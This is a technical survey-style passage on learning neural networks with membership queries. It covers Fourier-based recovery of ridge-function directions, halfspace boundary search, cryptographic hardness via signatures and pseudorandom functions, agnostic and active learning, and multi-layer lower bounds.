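The learner chooses a radius R, an accuracy ε and a failure probability η. The theorem applies whenever ν is below 1/N, where N is some polynomial in d, k, L, R, 1/θ, 1/ε and log(1/η). With probability at least 1 − η, the algorithm finds a sum of ridge functions that is within ε of F at every point of the ball of radius R. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in N.

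The algorithm can also list the directions. Each vector on the list is within ε of some vᵢ or −vᵢ. The list includes every direction whose response differs from each linear function by at least ε somewhere between −R and R.

### Why a direction becomes a line

The algorithm relies on the Fourier transform, which describes a function as a sum of waves. In d dimensions, a wave has the form cos(y·x) or sin(y·x), where the vector y is its frequency. The wave varies only in the direction of y, and it varies faster when y is longer. The transform assigns to each y the complex number

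F̂(y) = (2π)^(−d/2) ∫ F(x)e^(−iy·x) dx,

which measures how much of that wave F contains. Since e^(−iy·x) = cos(y·x) − i·sin(y·x), one complex number keeps track of both the cosine and the sine.

Now suppose F(x) = σ(v·x). The function σ(s) is a sum of waves such as cos(ts). Substituting s = v·x turns this wave into cos((tv)·x), which has frequency tv. All the frequencies of F therefore lie on the line through the origin in the direction v. A sum of k ridge functions has its frequencies on k such lines.

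In the example with two directions, F is a sum of only two waves. One has frequencies ±(2, 0), which lie on the line through v₁, and the other has frequencies ±(3, 4), which lie on the line through v₂. Each frequency appears with its opposite because sin(−y·x) = −sin(y·x). A response such as the sigmoid contains a continuous range of frequencies, which would spread along its whole line.

### Why the line becomes a tube

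The integral above does not converge for this F, because the sine waves never die away. Liu solves this by multiplying F(x) by the Gaussian weight

e^(−‖x‖²/(2ℓ²)),

which is close to 1 near the origin and almost zero at distances much greater than ℓ. The weighted function is no longer constant in the directions perpendicular to v, since it fades out over a distance of about ℓ. To describe such a slow change takes waves with perpendicular frequencies of up to about 1/ℓ. The line therefore thickens into a tube. At a distance r from the line, the transform equals its value at the nearest point of the line times

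e^(−ℓ²r²/2).

With ℓ = 10, this factor is 0.61 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.000004 at a distance of 0.5. A larger ℓ makes the tubes thinner, but the learner must then query inputs farther from the origin.

### Measuring one coordinate at a time

The learner still has to find the tubes. It could test a grid of frequencies in two dimensions, but with 100 inputs and 1,000 values for each coordinate, the grid would have 10³⁰⁰ points.

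Goldreich and Levin solved a similar problem in 1989 for functions of n bits. Such a function is a sum of 2ⁿ basic patterns, and their algorithm finds those with large coefficients without examining all of them. It measures the total weight of a whole group of patterns at once, drops the group if the weight is small, and otherwise splits it and measures the parts. Liu does the same with frequencies. A group consists of all frequencies whose first few coordinates are close to given values.

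To measure the weight in a slice, the learner queries pairs of inputs. It picks a random point z and a shift Δ, and multiplies the answers at z − Δ/2 and z + Δ/2. For a single wave sin(y·x), the product is

½cos(y·Δ) − ½cos(2y·z).

The second term averages to zero over a wide range of z, while the first depends only on the shift. In the example, the products of the two different waves also average to zero, which leaves

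½cos(2Δ₁) + ½cos(3Δ₁ + 4Δ₂).

Suppose the learner shifts only the first coordinate, so that Δ₂ = 0. It multiplies the products by cos(cΔ₁) and averages over many values of Δ₁. The result is about ¼ if c is 2 or 3, and about zero for any other positive c not very close to these. The learner thus finds the first coordinates of the two frequencies without testing any values for the second coordinates.

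It then fixes the first coordinate at 3, shifts both coordinates, and uses cos(3Δ₁ + cΔ₂) instead. Only c = 4 gives a large average, so one frequency is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the first coordinate is fixed at 2, only c = 0 gives a large average, which gives the direction (1, 0).

In general, the learner draws z and Δ from Gaussian distributions and averages

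F(z − Δ/2)·F(z + Δ/2)·e^(−‖Δ‖²/(4ℓ²) − iy·Δ).

Up to a known factor, this equals the total of |F̂|², for the weighted F, over the slice around y. Coordinates in which Δ is always zero don't affect the result. The method needs queries because the learner must choose the difference between the two inputs, and random examples in many dimensions almost never include two inputs that differ in only one or two coordinates.

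### Why more directions than dimensions do no harm

Splitting slices saves time only if few of them remain. Liu ensures this by choosing the coordinate axes at random and testing every point of a grid for the first two coordinates. Projecting onto these two coordinates turns the k lines in frequency space into k lines in a plane. Because the axes are random, these lines very probably still point in different directions, with gaps that are at worst polynomially smaller than θ.

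A point in this plane that is not too close to the origin can therefore lie near only one of the lines. Its position on that line determines the remaining coordinates, so from the third coordinate on, the learner keeps at most one value at each step. With 1,000 values per coordinate and 100 inputs, there are a million starting points. Following them all takes at most about 10¹¹ measurements instead of 10³⁰⁰.

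This argument does not use linear independence. A plane contains any number of distinct lines through the origin, so k can be much larger than d as long as the angles between the lines are not too small. The third direction that made the Hessian method fail only adds a third line here. Liu is interested in the case k > d because many interpretability researchers believe that models represent more features than they have dimensions, a phenomenon called superposition.

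If a frequency falls between two neighbouring grid values, both may pass the test. Keeping both at every step would double the number of candidates each time, or increase it by a factor of 2⁹⁸ over 98 coordinates. To avoid this, the algorithm tests a fine grid, keeps only one of several neighbouring values, and uses a thicker slice around it in later steps so that the true frequency stays inside.

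### What the assumptions prevent

All the tubes meet at the origin, where the learner cannot tell them apart. A point on one line at distance t from the origin is at least t·sin θ from every other line. This gap must be well above the tube width of 1/ℓ, so a small angle θ requires a large ℓ. The method also needs every response that matters to contain waves at some distance from the origin.

The Lipschitz condition guarantees such waves. After Gaussian weighting, almost all of the transform of s³ lies within about 1/ℓ of zero, so the search would miss it. But a response whose slope never exceeds L cannot match a cubic across a region of width ℓ if ℓ is large, because the cubic's slope grows without limit. Liu shows that only nearly linear responses can still have transforms concentrated near zero. All others have a detectable part at frequencies of order 1/√ℓ or more, far outside the region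 where the tubes overlap.

No algorithm could find the directions of linear responses, because x₁ + x₂, for example, is both a sum of two linear ridge functions and a single ridge function in the direction (1, 1)/√2. The learner recovers only the sum of the linear parts, which is enough to compute F.

The Lipschitz condition also limits the error from missing a narrow bump, as the bounds on the weights do for ReLU networks. If no slope exceeds 1, a learner aiming for accuracy ε can ignore any bump narrower than 2ε, because its height is less than ε.

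The search as described also requires bounded responses, and a ReLU is not bounded. Liu therefore applies the search to the slope of F along each coordinate axis, after averaging F over nearby points to smooth any creases. These slopes are again sums of ridge functions with the same directions, and the Lipschitz condition bounds their responses. A linear response has a constant slope, which the learner measures separately at the origin. The learner then integrates the recovered slopes to obtain F.

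### Recovering the responses

Once the learner has a direction v, it can measure the transform at points tv along the line by averaging

F(x)e^(−itv·x)

over random Gaussian inputs with standard deviation ℓ in each coordinate. Adding up the corresponding waves gives the response. The learner leaves out frequencies very close to zero, where the tubes overlap. Waves this slow are almost constant within the ball of radius R, and the condition σᵢ(0) = 0 determines the missing constant.

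This step works with random inputs, so the learner needs chosen queries only to find the directions. A learner with standard Gaussian examples could use the same average to check a guess for a frequency. But if the true frequency has length 2√d, a guess must be within a roughly constant distance of it, so there are exponentially many guesses to try.

### Errors in the answers

If F is at most 1 in absolute value and each answer is wrong by at most ν, the product of two answers is wrong by at most 2ν + ν². The learner does not divide by a small step, so the errors do not grow. The search succeeds as long as ν is well below each important direction's share of the total weight, which is at least one over a polynomial. For unbounded responses, the learner must divide by a step to measure slopes, but a step of √ν keeps the resulting error to about √ν times a polynomial.

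These bounds cover the worst case, in which all the errors push the average the same way. Independent random errors with mean zero are less harmful. The errors in the two answers of a pair are unrelated, so they do not change the average product of the two answers. Even errors of constant size would only increase the number of queries needed. Liu does not state this, but it follows directly from the formula for the average.

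| Result | Activation | Directions | Answers | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fornasier and colleagues, 2018 | unknown, smooth | at most d, linearly independent | exact | accurate on the unit ball |
| Fornasier and colleagues, 2022 | known, smooth | nearly d²/2, random | exact | weights and biases |
| Chen and colleagues | ReLU | any | exact | small average error |
| Liu | unknown, Lipschitz | any number, at least θ apart | errors up to 1/N | accurate on a chosen ball |

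This generality requires a very large number of queries. In Liu's proof, the grid for the first two coordinates has about 300ℓ⁶/d points, and ℓ must be at least 20(R + L)/Δ to find every response that varies by Δ. If R and L are close to 1, Δ = 0.01 and there are d = 100 inputs, the grid has more than 10²² starting points. A more careful analysis might reduce this number, but the current theorem does not describe a practical attack.

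### Easy with queries, hard from random examples

The triangle-wave networks of Li and colleagues are hard to learn from noisy random examples. Wherever Gaussian inputs are likely to fall, they compute φ(γ(w·x)), where w is a hidden direction. This function satisfies all the assumptions that the theorem makes about the function being learned. It is zero at the origin, and its slope is at most γ, which is polynomial in d. It has only one direction, however many ReLUs the network has, so the angle condition holds trivially.

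The two theorems' noise conditions are also compatible, since the hardness proof allows a standard deviation of one over any polynomial in d. Gaussian errors are unbounded, but the largest of polynomially many is very probably only about √(log d) times the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is slightly smaller than 1/N, both theorems apply to the same networks with the same noise. A Gaussian input almost always lies within 2√d of the origin, so accuracy on that ball also gives a small average error.

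We can infer a conditional separation by combining the two theorems, though neither paper states it. With queries, a learner can approximate these networks in polynomial time, but no polynomial-time learner using only random examples can do noticeably better than guessing the mean, unless a fast quantum algorithm exists for the lattice problem behind the hardness proof. Liu says only in general terms that queries avoid the known hardness for random examples.

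For the triangle wave, a short calculation confirms the inference without Fourier analysis. The wave is φ(t) = t for t between −¼ and ¼. If the learner knows γ, it can query the point with 1/(4γ) in coordinate j and zeros elsewhere. The answer is wⱼ/4, with an error of at most ν, so d queries give every coordinate of w to within 4ν. Random examples almost never come this close to the origin when d is large. For d = 100 and γ = 20, about one example in a hundred still falls on the same straight stretch of the wave, but the learner cannot tell from the labels which examples these are.

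Liu's theorem is more general, because the learner does not need to know γ or the shape of the wave. Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021) prove in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* that learning from random examples is hard for every response with period 1 and bounded slope, including the cosine, if the small errors in the labels can be arbitrary. The query theorem covers all of these responses.

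If the errors are below a small constant, about d·log(γ/ν) random examples are enough to learn a cosine, but Song and colleagues' algorithm for this takes exponential time. Their lattice method takes polynomial time and needs only d + 1 random examples when the errors are smaller than roughly e^(−d³). It recovers the whole number of periods that the cosine discards from each example, then solves a system of linear equations for w.

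The separation therefore depends on noise, so the error tolerance in Liu's theorem matters here. The theorem of Chen and colleagues also covers the triangle-wave networks, but only when the answers are exact, and the hardness proof does not apply in that case.

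## What if the answers are only yes or no, or no network fits them exactly?

The query algorithms described so far assume that the answers are numbers and that a network in the class produces them, exactly or up to a tiny error. But a classifier may return only a label such as "spam" or "not spam", and the labels in a real problem may not match any network in the class.

### Finding a boundary from yes-or-no answers

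A threshold unit outputs 1 if w·x is at least b and 0 otherwise. The inputs for which it outputs 1 form a halfspace, which is one side of a hyperplane. In a threshold network with one hidden layer, an output unit takes a weighted sum of k such units and outputs yes if the sum is large enough. The k hyperplanes divide the input space into cells, and the output is the same throughout each cell. The learner therefore has no slopes to measure and has to look for places where the output changes.

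Take a network that answers yes when both

x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 4 and 3x₁ − x₂ ≤ 6.

The answer is yes at (0, 0) and no at (5, 0), so the boundary crosses the segment between them. A binary search queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different answers, and repeats, converging to (2, 0). After 20 queries the remaining interval is about five millionths long.

A second search along the line x₂ = 0.1 leads to (2.0333, 0.1). The line through the two points, 3x₁ − x₂ = 6, is the boundary of the second unit. With d inputs, the learner needs d points on the hyperplane and solves d linear equations.

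The sideways step has to be small. If the learner searched along the line x₂ = 1, it would find (2, 1), which lies on the other unit's boundary, and would compute the wrong line, x₁ = 2. *The Precision of Query Points as a Resource for Learning Convex Polytopes* (Kwek and Goldberg, 2000) describes a test for this mistake. The learner reflects (2, 1) through (2, 0) and queries the resulting point, (2, −1). If both original points were on the same edge, the reflection would be too, and the answer would be yes, but here it is no.

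With numerical answers, a learner can find a break exactly by extending two linear pieces until they meet. A yes-or-no answer only narrows the interval that contains the threshold, so no finite number of queries can determine an arbitrary real threshold exactly. Kwek and Goldberg therefore assume that the weights are fractions whose numerators and denominators are at most some limit m. About 3 log₂ m queries then determine a threshold on a line.

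### Which units the search finds

Once the learner knows the hidden units, it can compute which are on for each random example, then use linear programming to find outer weights that reproduce the labels. But the search may not find all the units, because a segment between two examples can cross several hyperplanes, and the search can detect a unit only where switching it on or off changes the final answer.

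*Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries* (Baum, 1991) proves that a search of this kind learns networks with up to four hidden units in polynomial time. *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries* (Baum and Lang, 1990) explains that for larger networks, an opponent can choose the weights and the input distribution so that the search keeps finding some units and never finds others. Learning four units is still an improvement on learning from examples alone, where finding a network that fits is NP-hard even with two hidden units.

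This limit disappears if the output unit is an AND, which outputs yes only when all k hidden units are on. The yes inputs then form an intersection of halfspaces, a convex region with flat sides like the one in the example. A segment from a yes point to a no point leaves this region through some hyperplane. It crosses each hyperplane at most once, so the unit found by the search is still off at the no point. The learner searches from one yes point to every no point in its sample. For each no point, it finds a unit that is off there, and there are at most k different units to find.

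Baum's 1991 paper proves that this class can be learned in time polynomial in both d and k. According to Kwek and Goldberg, the proof assumes that hyperplanes are rarely extremely close together and that little of the probability lies right on the boundary. *PAC Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Membership Queries* (Kwek and Pitt, 1998) removes these assumptions and allows any distribution on the unit cube. Its algorithm uses queries to sort the no points into groups, so that each group is separated from the yes points by a single hyperplane of the target. It then constructs a separating halfspace for each group.

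The result is k halfspaces whose intersection gives the wrong answer with probability at most ε. The time is polynomial in d, k, 1/ε, the inverse of the failure probability, and log(1/r), where r is the smallest distance from the boundary to any example that is not on it. The dependence on r is logarithmic because halving r adds one step to a binary search. Kwek and Pitt also extend the algorithm to unions of separate convex regions, but the time then grows polynomially as the gap between the regions shrinks.

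Learning the same class from examples alone is much slower. *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (2026) gives the first algorithm that learns an intersection of even two halfspaces under an arbitrary distribution in less than exponential time. For any function of k halfspaces, it takes time

2^(√d·(log d)^O(k)).

Baum and Lang also tested the search on random threshold networks with 200 inputs and 200 hidden units. In each of five trials, it found at least 197 of the hidden units, and the resulting network classified at least 98% of new examples correctly. On smaller networks, with 30 or 50 hidden units, the search reached 99% accuracy in an hour and a half, while backpropagation was stuck at about 90% accuracy on the training data after 150 hours. The tests used 1990 computers and random networks, so the comparison is weak evidence about training today. But the worst cases that limit the theorem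 to four units did not show up in the random networks.

Another experiment shows why missing units may not matter. The target computed whether the number of ones in a string of 200 bits is odd, using 200 parallel hyperplanes, one for each increase in the count. The search found only 46 of the hyperplanes, but the copy was right on 99.7% of random strings because those 46 were near the middle, and a random string almost always has close to 100 ones.

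Exact recovery is more demanding. Kwek and Goldberg give an algorithm that identifies a bounded intersection of halfspaces exactly, starting from one interior point. It must check every corner of the region, because an undiscovered halfspace could cut off a tiny piece there, much as a ReLU network can have a narrow spike that queries miss. The running time is therefore polynomial in the number of corners and not just in the number of halfspaces. There can be far more corners than halfspaces. For example, a cube in d dimensions has 2d sides but 2^d corners.

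### When the inputs are bits

All these algorithms query points between the examples. Kwek and Goldberg observe that such points need more digits than the examples, and that this extra precision makes the task easy. An algorithm can't use extra precision if every input must be a string of bits.

Consider the formula

(x₁ AND NOT x₃ AND x₄) OR (NOT x₂ AND x₃).

The formula (x₁ AND NOT x₃ AND x₄) OR (x₃ AND NOT x₂) is in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which means it is an OR of terms, each an AND of variables or their negations. It is also a threshold network with one hidden layer. One hidden unit tests whether x₁ − x₃ + x₄ ≥ 2, the other tests whether x₃ − x₂ ≥ 1, and the output unit outputs yes if at least one test passes.

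Swapping yes and no turns this into

(NOT x₁ OR x₃ OR NOT x₄) AND (x₂ OR NOT x₃),

a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF), which is an AND of clauses. Each clause is a halfspace, so a CNF formula is an intersection of halfspaces. The algorithm of Kwek and Pitt could learn it by querying fractional inputs.

When the inputs are bits, a learner can still search for two strings that differ in one bit and have different answers. But there are no inputs between those two strings, so it can't measure where the threshold is. It also can't take a small sideways step, since the smallest step flips a whole bit and may switch other units.

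Angluin and Kharitonov (1991), in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, prove that queries may be useless when the answers are only yes or no. They assume that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but which no polynomial-size circuits can invert. Under this assumption, if DNF formulas are hard to learn from random examples drawn from any distribution that a polynomial-size circuit can generate, they are also hard to learn with queries. The same holds for CNF formulas and for one-hidden-layer threshold networks on bits. In each case, the learner only has to predict the label of a new example, not output a formula.

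The proof uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Someone without the secret key cannot sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. Given a CNF formula φ(x), construct a longer formula φ′(x, y, z) that is true only if

- φ(x) is true;
- y is a valid signature of x;
- z is a correct step-by-step record of the computation that checks the signature.

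Each step in the record involves only a few bits, so short clauses can check it. The formula φ′ is therefore also in CNF and only polynomially longer than φ.

Now suppose an algorithm Q can learn φ′ with queries. We can use Q to learn φ from random examples alone. We generate both keys ourselves, sign each random example x, add the record z, and pass the result to Q with the label of x. When Q makes a query (x, y, z), we have to answer it without being able to query φ:

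- If the signature or the record is invalid, the answer is no, whatever φ is.
- If both are valid and x is one of our examples, we already know the answer.
- If both are valid and x is new, we do not know the answer, but Q has forged a signature. This almost never happens if the scheme is secure.

Q therefore succeeds without any real queries, so φ was learnable from examples all along.

The signature offers no such protection if the network accepts fractional inputs. Let each clause be a unit that is on when the sum of its parts is at least ½, where NOT x counts as 1 − x. On bits, this is the usual OR. If the learner sets every entry of y and z to ½, it satisfies every clause that contains one of those entries. Every clause that checks the signature contains one, because a clause involving only x would reject some messages even when they are correctly signed. The answer then depends only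 on φ(x), so the learner can query φ at any x without forging a signature.

Angluin and Kharitonov's theorem leaves open whether DNF formulas are hard to learn from examples. Attias, Reyzin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions*, list three assumptions that each imply they are. The first is that no efficient algorithm can prove that typical random k-SAT formulas (a kind of random logic puzzle) have no solution. The second is that noisy linear equations are hard to solve even when each involves only a few variables. The third is that very simple generators of random-looking bits can be secure. Under the last two, learning is hard even when the number of terms grows arbitrarily slowly with the number of variables. If one-way functions of the required kind exist, any of the three also implies that polynomial-size DNF formulas are hard to learn with queries.

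These results depend on unusual input distributions. Only someone with the secret key can generate the signed strings. Angluin and Kharitonov leave open whether queries help on distributions that the learner can generate itself. Under the uniform distribution, the signed formula is trivial to learn because a random string almost never contains a valid signature, so the learner can always answer no.

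Queries help when the bits are independent. *Learning functions of halfspaces using prefix covers* (Gopalan, Klivans and Meka, 2012) gives an algorithm that learns any function of k halfspaces in time O((dk/ε)^(k+1)), querying only bit strings. For fixed k, this is polynomial in d and 1/ε. No earlier algorithm had achieved that, even for the intersection of two halfspaces under the uniform distribution.

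Queries also help when the formula is simpler. Valiant's 1984 paper gave a query algorithm for DNF formulas in which no variable is negated. The learner starts with a string whose answer is yes and changes its ones to zeros one at a time, undoing any change that turns the answer to no. The remaining ones mark the variables of a single term. The signature argument does not apply to these formulas because changing a zero to a one never turns their answer from yes to no, so they cannot reject an invalid signature.

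### Labels that no network fits

In agnostic learning, the label y(x) may be anything, and a query at x returns it. Let opt be the smallest average error of any function in the class. The learner must find a function with error at most opt + ε. For real-valued functions, the error is usually the mean squared difference, and for yes-or-no labels it is the probability of a wrong answer.

Even a tiny mismatch can make a learner that measures creases fail. For example, adding the wave 0.01·sin(1000x₁) to a ReLU network causes a mean squared change of only about 0.00005, but the wave's slope varies between −10 and 10. The wave's gradients then obscure the network's when the learner measures them at a very small scale.

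Queries do not help an agnostic learning algorithm that has to work for every input distribution. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie conjectured this in 1994, and Feldman (2009) proves it for yes-or-no labels in *On The Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning*. The proof again relies on answering the queries without access to the unknown function.

Suppose an algorithm Q learns a class agnostically with queries. Draw a large random sample and run Q as if the sample were the entire distribution. If Q queries a point in the sample, return the label of that point. If it queries any other point, return an arbitrary answer, such as yes. (If a point appears with both labels, first remove the two copies, since every function is right about exactly one of them.)

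The invented answers do no harm because points outside the sample have probability zero, so they do not affect any function's error. Agnostic learning also does not require the labels to fit the class. Q must therefore find a function that is nearly the best on the sample. If the sample is large enough for the complexity of the functions involved, that function is also nearly the best on the original distribution. The trick would fail if Q required answers from a network in the class, because the invented answers might not fit any such network.

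This proof replaces the input distribution with a sample, so it does not apply to algorithms designed for one fixed distribution. For uniformly random bits, Feldman constructs a class that is easy to learn agnostically with queries but hard to learn from examples alone. The construction uses pseudorandom functions, which no efficient procedure can tell from random ones, so it again assumes that one-way functions exist. Feldman in 2008 and, independently, Gopalan, Kalai and Klivans raised the question, then open, of whether queries also help with a class as simple as halfspaces.

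### Smoothing the labels

Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Agnostically Learning Multi-index Models with Queries*, show that queries do help when the inputs are Gaussian. From random examples, agnostic learning takes time

d^poly(1/ε),

even for a single ReLU or a single halfspace. Fitting a polynomial to the data achieves this, and there are matching lower bounds for statistical query learners and, under cryptographic assumptions, for all efficient algorithms. With queries, the time falls to

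poly(d)·2^poly(1/ε).

For example, if d = 1,000 and the exponent poly(1/ε) is 20 in both formulas, then d^20 is 10⁶⁰, while 2^20 is about a million.

The algorithm first smooths the labels. It replaces y(x) by

ỹ(x) = E[y(√(1 − ρ²)·x + ρz)],

where z is a standard Gaussian vector and ρ is a small number. This is an average of the labels around x. The factor √(1 − ρ²) ensures that if x is a standard Gaussian input, so is the point where the learner makes the query. The gradient of ỹ is

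∇ỹ(x) = (√(1 − ρ²)/ρ)·E[z·y(√(1 − ρ²)·x + ρz)].

The learner can estimate it by averaging over a polynomial number of queries, even if y itself has no gradient. With ρ = 0.1, smoothing multiplies the wave in the example above by e^(−5000), so it practically disappears.

Smoothing can change the labels a great deal, making a rapidly alternating label almost constant, but the learner only needs the best function in the class to stay nearly the best. Under Gaussian inputs, the average of f·ỹ equals the average of f̃·y, where ỹ is the smoothed label and f̃ is f smoothed the same way. If f changes slowly, f̃ is close to f, so smoothing the labels hardly affects their correlation with f. For squared error, the resulting loss is at most proportional to ρ²L, where L bounds the average squared length of the gradient of every f in the class.

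The next step reduces the dimension. The learner estimates the matrix

M = E[∇ỹ(x)∇ỹ(x)ᵀ].

For a unit vector v, vᵀMv is the average squared slope of ỹ in the direction v. The learner keeps the eigenvectors of M whose eigenvalues exceed a threshold of about ε²/k, where k is the number of directions on which the functions in the class depend. The labels may also vary strongly in directions irrelevant to the best function, but the number of eigenvectors kept is still at most polynomial in k and 1/ε. This is because the eigenvalues sum to the average squared length of the gradient of ỹ, which smoothing keeps bounded.

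Dropping the other directions is safe. The best function depends on at most k directions, so at most k of the dropped ones can matter to it. Each accounts for at most about ε²/k of the variation in ỹ, so together they account for at most about ε².

The learner then fits a polynomial in the remaining directions to random examples. The number of coefficients depends on k and ε but not on d. The learner therefore needs queries only to find the right subspace.

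The same method works for larger classes. The table compares Diakonikolas and colleagues' running times with those of the best known agnostic algorithms that use only random examples.

| Class | Random examples | With queries |
|---|---|---|
| one ReLU or one halfspace | d^poly(1/ε) | poly(d)·2^poly(1/ε) |
| k ReLUs, positive outer weights | d^poly(1/ε) | poly(d)·O(k)^poly(1/ε) |
| k ReLUs, mixed signs | d^poly(k/ε) | poly(d)·2^poly(k/ε) |
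| intersection of k halfspaces | d^poly(log(k)/ε) | poly(d)·2^poly(log(k)/ε) |
| any function of k halfspaces | d^poly(k/ε) | poly(d)·2^poly(k/ε) |

The algorithm of Chen, Klivans and Meka is polynomial in d, k and 1/ε when the answers come exactly from a ReLU network. In the agnostic setting, the exponential dependence on 1/ε may be unavoidable if the learner has to output a ReLU or a halfspace. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove this assuming that the small-set expansion problem, which involves finding poorly connected groups of nodes in a graph, has no polynomial-time algorithm.

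Their argument starts from the correlation between the labels and σ(v·x). An opponent can choose the labels so that this correlation almost equals any given polynomial in v whose terms all have degree four. Finding the best ReLU then means finding the unit vector that maximises the polynomial, which is hard under the assumption. Queries cannot help because the problem stays hard even for a learner with a complete description of the labels. This hardness result does not apply to the algorithm in the table, which outputs a polynomial instead of a network. Whether such a learner could be faster is an open question.

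### Choosing any input or choosing from a pool

In many applications the learner has a large pool of unlabelled inputs and pays for each label. It can choose which of these inputs to have labelled, but it cannot create new ones. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) compares this kind of access, called label queries, with membership queries at arbitrary points.

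The target is a halfspace under Gaussian inputs, and p is the probability of its smaller side. If the boundary passes through the origin, so that p = ½, about d·log(1/ε) label queries are enough. For small p, choosing from a pool hardly helps. A learner with a pool of m inputs needs about

d/(p·log m)

labels, up to slower-growing factors, to bring its error below p/2. Random examples already achieve this with about d/p labels. To do much better, the pool would have to be exponentially large in d.

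The difficulty comes from high-dimensional geometry. As with a ReLU that is rarely on, finding the first point on the smaller side takes about 1/p labels. With membership queries, the learner can then find more using few labels by querying nearby. But in a pool of random points, almost all pairs are nearly perpendicular. For d = 1,000, the cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about 0.03. The pool has no other point close to the one just found, so finding the next one on the smaller side takes about 1/p labels again. The average of these points indicates the direction of the halfspace only after the learner has found about d of them.

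With membership queries, the algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues needs about

min(1/p, 1/ε) + d·polylog(1/ε)

queries, where polylog stands for a power of the logarithm. It works with arbitrary labels and runs in polynomial time, but its error may be a constant times opt, plus ε. Polynomial-time algorithms for random examples also reach this weaker goal, so the queries here save labels but do not make an otherwise infeasible task feasible. If the learner already has a few random examples from the smaller side, perhaps from an old training set, it can skip the search and needs only the second term.

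Queries may not help if they have to stay too close to the data. For uniformly random bits, *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (2012) shows that an agnostic learner gains nothing from queries that differ from a random example in only a constant number of bits. The smoothing algorithm for Gaussian inputs uses queries much farther from the data, each changing every coordinate of the original input.

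## Do queries still suffice with more than one hidden layer?

Chen, Klivans and Meka's algorithm learns any one-hidden-layer ReLU network from queries in polynomial time. If a standard cryptographic assumption holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every network with six hidden layers from queries. For two hidden layers, a known algorithm learns most networks with a narrow first layer. The cases in between are open.

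### Functions that look random to every learner

A pseudorandom function is a family of functions fₛ from bit strings to {0, 1}, one for each secret key s. Anyone who knows the key can compute fₛ quickly. Without the key, no polynomial-time procedure can tell fₛ from a function whose values are independent coin tosses, even if the procedure chooses its own queries.

Valiant observed in 1984 that no polynomial-time learner can learn a class that contains such a family. Suppose such a learner existed. Given a black box that holds either fₛ or a truly random function, we could run the learner, answer its queries from the box, and compare its prediction at a random string x with the box's answer.

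- If the box holds fₛ, the prediction is right noticeably more than half the time.
- If the box holds a random function, its value at x is a fresh coin toss, unless the learner has already queried x. The learner has seen only polynomially many of the 2^d strings, so this almost never happens, and the prediction is right half the time.

Repeating the comparison at other strings shows which function is in the box, and this contradicts the definition. The argument works for any kind of predictor the learner outputs, even one only slightly better than guessing. A narrow spike, by contrast, prevents only exact learning.

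### From bit strings to real inputs

ReLU networks accept any real vector, so a learner might be able to get around the argument. In the signature example of the previous section, setting some inputs to ½ bypassed the signature check. A network that computes a pseudorandom function on bits might likewise reveal its key at fractional inputs.

The natural remedy is to convert each coordinate to a bit first. Let sign(t) be 1 for positive t and 0 otherwise, and consider f(sign z), where sign acts on each coordinate of z. If z is Gaussian, sign z is a uniformly random bit string. But the sign function jumps at zero and a ReLU network is continuous, so the network has to use a ramp that rises from 0 at −δ to 1 at δ. Between −δ and δ, the ramp outputs a fraction. Random examples rarely land in this range if δ is small, but a learner with queries can choose inputs that do.

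Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, found a way to make such inputs useless. Each coordinate incurs a penalty of 1 if it is within δ of zero, and no penalty if it is at least 2δ away. In between, the penalty falls linearly. Let bad(z) be the sum of the penalties. The lifted network is

F(z) = ReLU(f(ramp(z)) − bad(z)).

If some coordinate is within δ of zero, bad(z) is at least 1. The value of f is at most 1, so F(z) is zero whatever f does with the fraction. (A network built from ramps that stay between 0 and 1 never exceeds 1, even at fractional inputs.) If no coordinate is that close to zero, ramp(z) equals sign z. Hence, for every real vector z,

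F(z) = ReLU(f(sign z) − bad(z)).

For example, let d = 2, δ = 0.01 and f(1, 0) = f(1, 1) = 1.

| Query z | sign z | bad(z) | F(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, −1.2) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0.7, 0.015) | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.7, 0.004) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

Daniely and Vardi used the lift for random examples. In their 2022 paper on two-hidden-layer networks, Chen and colleagues observe that it also works for queries. Suppose a learner can learn lifted networks, and we can query fₛ only on bit strings. When the learner queries a real vector z, we query fₛ at sign z, subtract bad(z), and apply the ReLU. We can compute bad(z) because it does not depend on the key. The learner receives exactly the right answer, so querying real vectors gives it no more information than querying bit strings.

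We turn the learner's output h into a predictor for fₛ. Given a random string x, we draw a Gaussian vector z whose signs match x and predict 1 if h(z) is above ½. Suppose the mean squared error of h is at most 1/16. Where bad(z) is zero, a wrong prediction means that h(z) is off by at least ½, so its squared error is at least ¼. This can happen for at most a quarter of inputs. With δ = 1/(100d), bad(z) is nonzero for fewer than 2% of inputs. The predictor is therefore right at least 73% of the time, which is impossible for a pseudorandom function.

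The lift adds one hidden layer for the ramps and one for the outer ReLU. If networks of polynomial size with L hidden layers can compute a pseudorandom function, then no polynomial-time learner with queries can reach an error of 1/16 on all networks of polynomial size with L + 2 hidden layers.

### How many layers the hard networks need

A ReLU network can simulate a circuit of threshold gates layer by layer, replacing each gate with a ramp. The question is then how few layers of gates can compute a pseudorandom function.

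The shallowest construction that Chen and colleagues cite under a widely believed assumption has four layers, which makes networks with six hidden layers hard to learn. The assumption, called decisional Diffie–Hellman, concerns groups in which it is easy to compute a power gᵃ but hard to recover a from it. Under this assumption, someone who sees gᵃ and gᵇ for random a and b cannot tell gᵃᵇ from a random element. A quantum computer could, so the result covers only learners that run on ordinary computers.

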